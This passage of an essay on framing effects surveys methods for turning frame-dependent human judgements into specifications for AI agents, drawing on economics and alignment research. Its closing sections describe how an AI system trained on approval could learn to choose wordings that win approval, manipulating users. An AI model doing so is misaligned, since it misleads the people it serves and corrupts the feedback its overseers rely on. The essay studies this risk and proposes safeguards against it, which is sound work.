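Huang's results also suggest that training contributes to the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily towards "no", while Sonnet 5, a later model from the same company, leaned slightly towards "yes". If both had simply copied a habit from human text, they should have leaned the same way.

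People who rate models' answers one at a time could miss such biases. One rater may find a model's advice against leaving the meeting sensible, and another may find its advice against staying sensible. Neither sees the contradiction, just as a juror who hears one case can't see how its award compares with others. Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the Llama comparison, told Dolan that ratings of models' answers are not enough to detect these biases and that developers need to test for inconsistency directly.

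## Ways to build a specification from answers that depend on the frame

A developer who finds that people's answers depend on the wording still has to decide what the agent should aim for. The methods for doing this are easiest to compare on a single set of results, such as those of the original disease problem, where 72% of people chose the sure programme in the "saved" version and 22% in the "die" version. If an agent had to choose between two such programmes on the public's behalf, these results could lead it to prefer the sure programme, prefer the gamble, rank them equally or reach no decision, depending on the method.

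### Pooling the answers

The easiest method is to put all the answers together and ignore the wording. As with the lung cancer figures, the result then depends on how many people read each version:

| Share of respondents who read the "saved" version | Choose the sure programme | Its score relative to the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | −0.99 |
| 50% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 56% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 67% | +0.71 |

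Whoever chooses the mix of frames determines the resulting value, and may do so unintentionally, for instance by writing most of the questions in terms of lives saved. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the usual training methods compress people's judgements into a single score meant to apply everywhere. Halpern and Micha treat the ways of gathering and combining those judgements as choices that build in different moral aims.

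The result of an even mix depends on how the developer counts wordings, so the mix may not be neutral. If she adds a second question about lives saved that draws the same answers as the existing one, and gives each of the three versions to a third of the respondents, support for the sure programme rises from 47% to 55%.

Even with only two wordings, an equal mix can make opinion look more divided than it is. Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that it pulls a vote towards 50%, which matters when a proposal needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 40% of voters would support a proposal under either wording, 10% would oppose it under either, and 50% would support it only under the more favourable one. An equal mix gives 65% support, just short of two-thirds, although four-fifths of the voters whose view doesn't depend on the wording are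 in favour.

Pooling also treats every answer as a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether answers reflect preferences before combining them. Someone who picks one option over another in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, which a model can reasonably learn. But she may also have no view, or be responding to the wording or the order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or give less weight to answers with no view behind them, rewrite faulty questions, and interpret preferences that people form on the spot with caution.

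### Keeping only what every frame supports

A developer could instead act only on choices that survive every change of wording. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give this idea a precise form. They describe a choice situation as a set of options X together with an "ancillary condition" d, a feature of the setting that may affect what a person chooses but shouldn't matter to somebody choosing on her behalf. A frame is one such condition. If C(X, d) stands for whatever she is willing to choose in that situation, then

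$$x \, P^* \, y \quad \text{if } y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available}$$

A person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. Someone who picks the sure programme in both versions of the disease problem unambiguously chooses it over the gamble. If someone's choice switches between versions, the rule ranks neither programme above the other.

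Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are, as long as researchers know what she would choose from every finite set of options. They also prove that no other rule ranks more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

The prospect theory formula shows how much the rule might leave undecided. Suppose the sure programme saved some number of people other than 200. Someone who followed the formula exactly would choose the sure programme in both versions if it saved at least 222 people, and the gamble in both if it saved at most 172. Between 173 and 221, her choice would depend on the wording, so the rule wouldn't settle which programme to choose. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that an agent could respect people's choices whenever one programme was clearly better, even though it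 would get no guidance in the original problem.

The size of the undecided region also depends on which frames the developer includes. Adding a frame can only remove rankings, because it gives the person another chance to choose differently. With DeKay's most lopsided pair of descriptions, support for the sure programme ranged from 18% to 89%. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if the list of frames covered every conceivable situation, people's choices might become almost useless as a guide.

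Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to exclude situations in which people misperceive their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this does not show that they want to be run over. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that someone makes in one of these situations and that contradicts their choices in other situations. To identify these situations, they would accept evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or a simple test of what the person had understood.

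If tests showed that people misread the incomplete descriptions in the disease problem, a developer could use this remedy to remove them. That would leave less undecided, since complete descriptions more than halved the framing effect in DeKay's experiment. The evidence of misreading matters because without it a developer could remove whichever wording gave the unwelcome answer.

The rule also requires someone to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour is a feature of the car rather than the setting. They admit that analysts may draw the line differently, and it is especially hard to draw for category assignment. If a passenger cares whether she is paying a tax or an offset, it isn't obvious that the label is only part of the setting.

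Where choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel would "live with whatever ambiguity remains". An economist can leave the conflict unresolved, but an agent in charge of the response to a disease has to act, since doing nothing would also have consequences. The agent could at least treat either programme as acceptable and decide on other grounds, such as cost.

### Counting the people who don't switch

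Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs to know what each person would choose in every frame, but most experiments show each person only one. Goldin and Reck found a way to learn about people who would choose consistently without identifying any of them. Applied to the disease problem, their method makes four assumptions:

- The wording affects which programme people choose, but not which one they prefer.
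- Who reads which version is unrelated to how they would choose, as when researchers assign versions at random.
- People who would choose the same programme in both versions prefer that programme.
- Nobody moves against the frame, by choosing the sure programme in the "die" version and the gamble in the "saved" version.

If nobody moves against the frame, the 22% who chose the sure programme in the "die" version would also have chosen it in the "saved" version. Likewise, the 28% who chose the gamble in the "saved" version would have chosen it in the "die" version too. Half the population is therefore consistent, and the share of that half who prefer the sure programme is

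$$\frac{0.22}{0.22 + 0.28} = 0.44$$

That corresponds to a score of −0.24, twice as far below zero as the score from an even mix.

The preferences of the other 50% remain unknown, so the share of the whole population that prefers the sure programme could be anywhere from 22% (if they all prefer the gamble) to 72% (if they all prefer the sure programme). We can't narrow this range from the data without further assumptions.

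Without the assumption that nobody moves against the frame, the share of consistent people who prefer the sure programme could be anywhere from zero to 44%, and the share of the whole population anywhere from zero to 94%. But the conclusions change little if only a few people move against the frame. About 4% did when McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions of a similar problem. If the same were true here, 43% of consistent people would prefer the sure programme, and the share of the whole population would be between 18% and 76%.

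The assumption that consistent people choose what they prefer can also fail, because people may make the same mistake in every frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of a person who is too impatient to wait for a larger payment. Changing which payment she receives by default won't expose her impatience if she takes the earlier one either way.

Goldin and Reck warn against assuming that people who switch with the frame would, on reflection, divide in the same way as those who don't. They studied pension plans that some employees had to opt into and others had to opt out of, and found that the employees most influenced by this difference were more likely to prefer enrolling. An estimate of support for the plan based only on the consistent employees would therefore have been too low. In the disease problem, people with strong feelings about certainty may find it easier to ignore the wording,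 and they may not be typical.

One correction is to compare people who are alike in education, age and other recorded traits, and assume that within each group, whether someone switches answers with the frame is unrelated to what they prefer. Another is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want, for example by hurrying some of them. If more people then follow the wording, researchers can work out what the additional switchers prefer. Varying the time people have might not work well for the disease problem, however, because the framing effect was no smaller when Schwitzgebel and Cushman made people wait and reflect before answering.

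Some people would stop at 44% because they think anyone who switches has no preference worth counting. That excludes half the population, and the choice of whom to exclude can change the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues studied two collections of ratings that developers use to train language models and found that inconsistency tended to shift ratings in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

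Raters whose answers change can distort a specification, but raters with stable answers aren't necessarily better judges. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, participants who weighed more features of the patients changed their answers more often. A developer who kept only stable participants would therefore favour people who considered fewer features.

### Subtracting the bias

If researchers knew how far each wording pushed people, they could subtract the push and keep everyone's answers. Suppose the score in each version is the sum of people's real preference for the sure programme, v, and the push from that version's wording, b:

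$$v + b_{\text{saved}} = 0.94 \qquad\qquad v + b_{\text{die}} = -1.27$$

There are two equations and three unknowns, so the data fit many different accounts of what people want:

| Assumption | Push from "saved" | Push from "die" | Real preference for the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "die" distorts | 0 | −2.21 | +0.94 |
| Only "saved" distorts | +2.21 | 0 | −1.27 |
| Both distort equally | +1.1 | −1.1 | −0.16 |
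| People care only about the expected number of survivors | +0.94 | −1.27 | 0 |

Every row predicts exactly 72% and 22%, so collecting more answers wouldn't help choose between them. A third wording wouldn't help either, because it would add one equation and one more unknown.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Observers see only the behaviour, π, where

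$$p(R) = \pi$$

To make the task as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any reward function at all, some planner turns it into exactly that behaviour. Three of the possible explanations are absurd:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever she wants.
- She wants precisely whatever she does, so she never makes a mistake.
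- She wants the opposite of whatever she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

An agent that knows only a person's behaviour has no safe option either, because whatever it does, some reward function consistent with that behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

Scientists usually resolve such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. A realistic explanation has to describe hundreds of human biases, but a short program can convert a record of behaviour into the claim that the person wanted to do everything they did. And if a realistic explanation exists, there is another of about the same length in which both the values and the planner are reversed, so that the person pursues the opposite goals and fails at them in a way that produces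 the same behaviour.

The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the basic result, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that some contrived languages would make the realistic explanation the shortest, and claim only that reasonable languages wouldn't.

They conclude that anyone who infers values from behaviour has to add "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. They compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The Bradley-Terry model already contains one such assumption, that departures from a person's values are random, with serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones. Random mistakes may explain why people waver over kidney patients, but not a shift from 72% to 22%.

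In practice, nobody believes that people want the opposite of everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which they take as evidence that humans share some normative assumptions. A developer could build those assumptions into the model, so the result doesn't show that learning values is hopeless. The result is more of a problem for framing effects, because people don't share an assumption about which of the two wordings shows what a person really values.

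### Whether there is a preference to recover

Economists call this kind of correction preference purification. When a person's choices are inconsistent, they treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to reconstruct what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there is always something to reconstruct. They argue that the method pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what she does. Economists assume that this inner agent exists and has consistent preferences, but nobody has explained its psychology.

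Infante and colleagues use an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and asked what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Either way, a student went home with a mug or with money, so it is hard to see why the valuation should double. But the conflict doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Perfect reasoning might not settle the question either, since a person can reason perfectly and still have no exact price for a mug.

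They accept that some mistakes are clear. If two energy companies sell the same product and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, she has made a mistake by a standard that doesn't depend on her point of view. Tversky and Kahneman's paired choices about money were like this, because one combination was $10 better whatever happened. The disease problem is more like the mugs, because it has no equivalent of a lower bill to show which choice was wrong.

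*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On this view, a purified preference is one that fits with her other attitudes, so economists don't have to imagine an inner agent who does the reasoning. This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but coherence alone often won't pick out one preference, because a person could make her attitudes fit together by always choosing the sure programme or by always choosing the gamble.

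*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to an earlier choice of principle. Some economists assume that a person's real preferences can't depend on context, while others start from consumer sovereignty, the principle that gives authority to what people choose. When choices do depend on context, these starting points can lead to different conclusions about what is good for the person, and we can't tell from the choices which is right.

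### Gathering judgements differently

Since correcting the answers afterwards requires so many assumptions, a developer may do better to change the questions. She can describe both options completely, show people several wordings together, or have them judge a case alongside a different kind of case, as the Texan jurors did. These changes remove some misunderstandings and bring more considerations to mind, but some people keep both conflicting answers even after seeing the wordings side by side.

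A good questionnaire also has to test whether answers change when they should. According to the University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, a blog post on survey design, research since the 1980s has found that stated preferences respond to superficial changes in a question but too little to substantive ones. A person who always chooses the sure programme would pass any test of consistency between wordings, but if she still chose it when it saved only 20 people, she would probably not be weighing lives at all. Developers therefore need to vary the numbers as well as the words.

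It is now easy to write many versions of a question, but still hard to keep the facts the same across them. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes a set of reworded dilemmas that add vivid detail, appeal to a value such as security, or mention the long term. One example, about sacrificing a child, received full marks for preserving the facts, even though the disaster that "might" extinguish civilisation in the original is "certain and absolute" in the reworded version. People who answered the two versions differently might only be responding to the change in probability.

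Other proposals filter the judgements themselves. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, would base AI policy on moral intuitions, which they define as moral judgements that people make automatically and with confidence. They would collect these in controlled experiments to reduce bias, then ask people to justify them to one another. They would leave any remaining reasonable conflicts to public discussion and political decision.

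Requiring confidence could help, because framing has less effect on strongly held views. But it may also leave few judgements about unfamiliar choices, where a developer most needs guidance. Preferring quick judgements to reflective ones does little harm if reflection protects against framing as weakly as it did for the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

Cecchini and colleagues also describe Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, a method that Julian Savulescu and others developed. Reflective equilibrium is the philosopher John Rawls's term for what people reach when they revise their general principles or their verdicts on cases until the two fit. In the collective version, researchers survey the public and screen the answers for prejudice. Policymakers then look for policies that both public attitudes and the main ethical theories support. An agent following this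 method would need more than a majority's answer to a single question before acting. But the main ethical theories may not settle the disease problem, since the two programmes are equally good under a theory that counts only expected survivors.

A developer could also aim at what people would want if they were fully informed and reasoned well. Dale and Saad (2024) distinguish these preferences from people's actual ones in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Full information would help a patient who doesn't know the risks of surgery. In the disease problem, people already have all the relevant facts once both descriptions are complete, so any improvement has to come from better reasoning. A person may conclude by reasoning that her two answers ought to match, but that doesn't settle which one to change.

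### Whether reflection depends on where it starts

The surveys about foreign reporters show how people can reach different conclusions by reasoning from different starting points. Most respondents followed the principle that the two countries should treat reporters alike, but more of them favoured restrictions when the question about Russian reporters came first.

A defender of reflection can reply that answering two survey questions is hardly reflection, and that longer discussion might make the groups' answers converge. Researchers could test this by giving two groups different wordings at first, then showing both groups all the wordings and the best arguments, and letting them deliberate for several days. If their answers converged, the starting frame would matter much less. Arguments for and against description invariance hardly changed the views of McKenzie and colleagues' participants,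 which isn't encouraging, but reading a few arguments is very different from days of discussion.

Bernheim and Rangel object to resolving conflicts between people's answers by asking them which of their own answers should count, because a choice between choices is just another choice, made in a setting of its own. Their example is someone who prefers one reward when choosing in advance and another when the moment comes. If she decides in advance which of these choices to respect, she does so from the same distance in time as one of the choices she is judging. She could make a further choice about whether to trust that decision, but there is no natural place to stop. Her second thoughts can still have value, but preferring them to her first thoughts needs a reason other than that she chose them.

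Dale and Saad raise a deeper worry about reflection that begins from people's existing values. They give the example of learning that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that causes the belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that evolution is like the pill, because it gave people values that helped them reproduce, whether or not they were correct. A person who learns that she chose a programme because of the word "saved" is in a similar position. If all her starting values had such origins, she wouldn't make them right by making them consistent.

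Dale and Saad claim only that a developer has to allow for the possibility that these arguments succeed. They favour a parliamentary approach, where competing moral views share influence over what the agent does, so that a single doubtful view doesn't decide everything. Somebody would still have to decide how much influence each view gets, and a survey on that question would also be framed in some way.

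### Underdefined values

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on inferring preferences with Sören Mindermann, thinks it is often a mistake to ask which answer shows a person's real values. His example is the reporters. Some Americans in the survey no doubt had firm views about press freedom or national security, but most were probably mildly attached to both, and the first question drew their attention to one. Armstrong calls their values underdetermined, meaning that the facts about them don't settle what they would want in every case.

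He expects this to get worse. People have the least settled views on issues they have thought about least, and AI may create many choices that nobody has faced before. People will fit each new choice into a moral framework they already have, but often several frameworks will fit, and which one they use may depend on their mood or political loyalty.

If this is right, developers have to complete people's values as well as discover them. Armstrong argues that there may be several safe ways to do this, and that choosing among them is itself a value judgement. For example, when he considers whether people show their true values when drunk, he answers by asking whether you want that to be true, and adds that people will probably decide this while sober. Herodotus wrote that the Persians debated important matters both drunk and sober, and acted only if they approved both times. This applies Bernheim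 and Rangel's rule to two frames, and it works only if someone has already decided that disapproval while drunk is enough to reject a proposal.

Even when a person's values are underdetermined, they limit how a developer can complete them. The person who follows the prospect theory formula has no settled choice when the sure programme saves 200 people, but she does when it saves 300. A developer who completed her values in a way that meant rejecting the sure programme at 300 would be overruling her.

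### When the system chooses the words

Armstrong mainly worries that an agent able to influence the circumstances that form people's values can change the values it is supposed to serve. Wording is one of the easiest ways to do this. If a system will score well when people approve the sure programme, it could use the wording that got 89% support in DeKay's experiment. If it will score well when they reject the programme, it could use the wording that got 18%, and every statement in both questions would still be true.

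Training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. If developers reward a system whenever people approve its proposals, and the system tries many wordings, training will reinforce the phrasings that win approval. The system's record would then show satisfied users whose stated values matched its actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own values badly. That definition works only once somebody has settled what those values are. If only the word "die" distorts people's judgement, a system that uses it is manipulating them, and one that says "saved" is helping them see clearly. The percentages also fit the opposite account, in which only "saved" distorts judgement and the system that uses it is the one manipulating people.

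One proposed answer to Armstrong is to accept that people are inconsistent and build systems that present the world in ways people would approve of. He replies that choosing how to present it amounts to choosing among their values. This seems right, because a person might approve of a system that always described outcomes in terms of lives saved, and also of one that always described them in terms of deaths.

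Some protections don't require a theory of real values. Developers could fix the wording of questions before anyone knows which answer will favour the system, and have a separate organisation ask them. They could also allow the system to act only on choices that stay the same under every wording on a list. The system would then gain nothing by picking the most favourable wording. It could still gain by shortening the list, because people contradict themselves less when they see fewer frames, so somebody else has to control the list.

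*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues for monitoring people's values over time. Once interaction with a system helps to form what people want, satisfying their preferences isn't a sufficient goal, and someone has to say which changes in those preferences count as improvements. Developers would also have to measure how the system's questions and interface alter people's values over long periods. The paper proposes stricter requirements for systems with more influence. A program that asks someone which of two films to watch might need few such checks, while one that asks the public how to respond to an epidemic would need many more.
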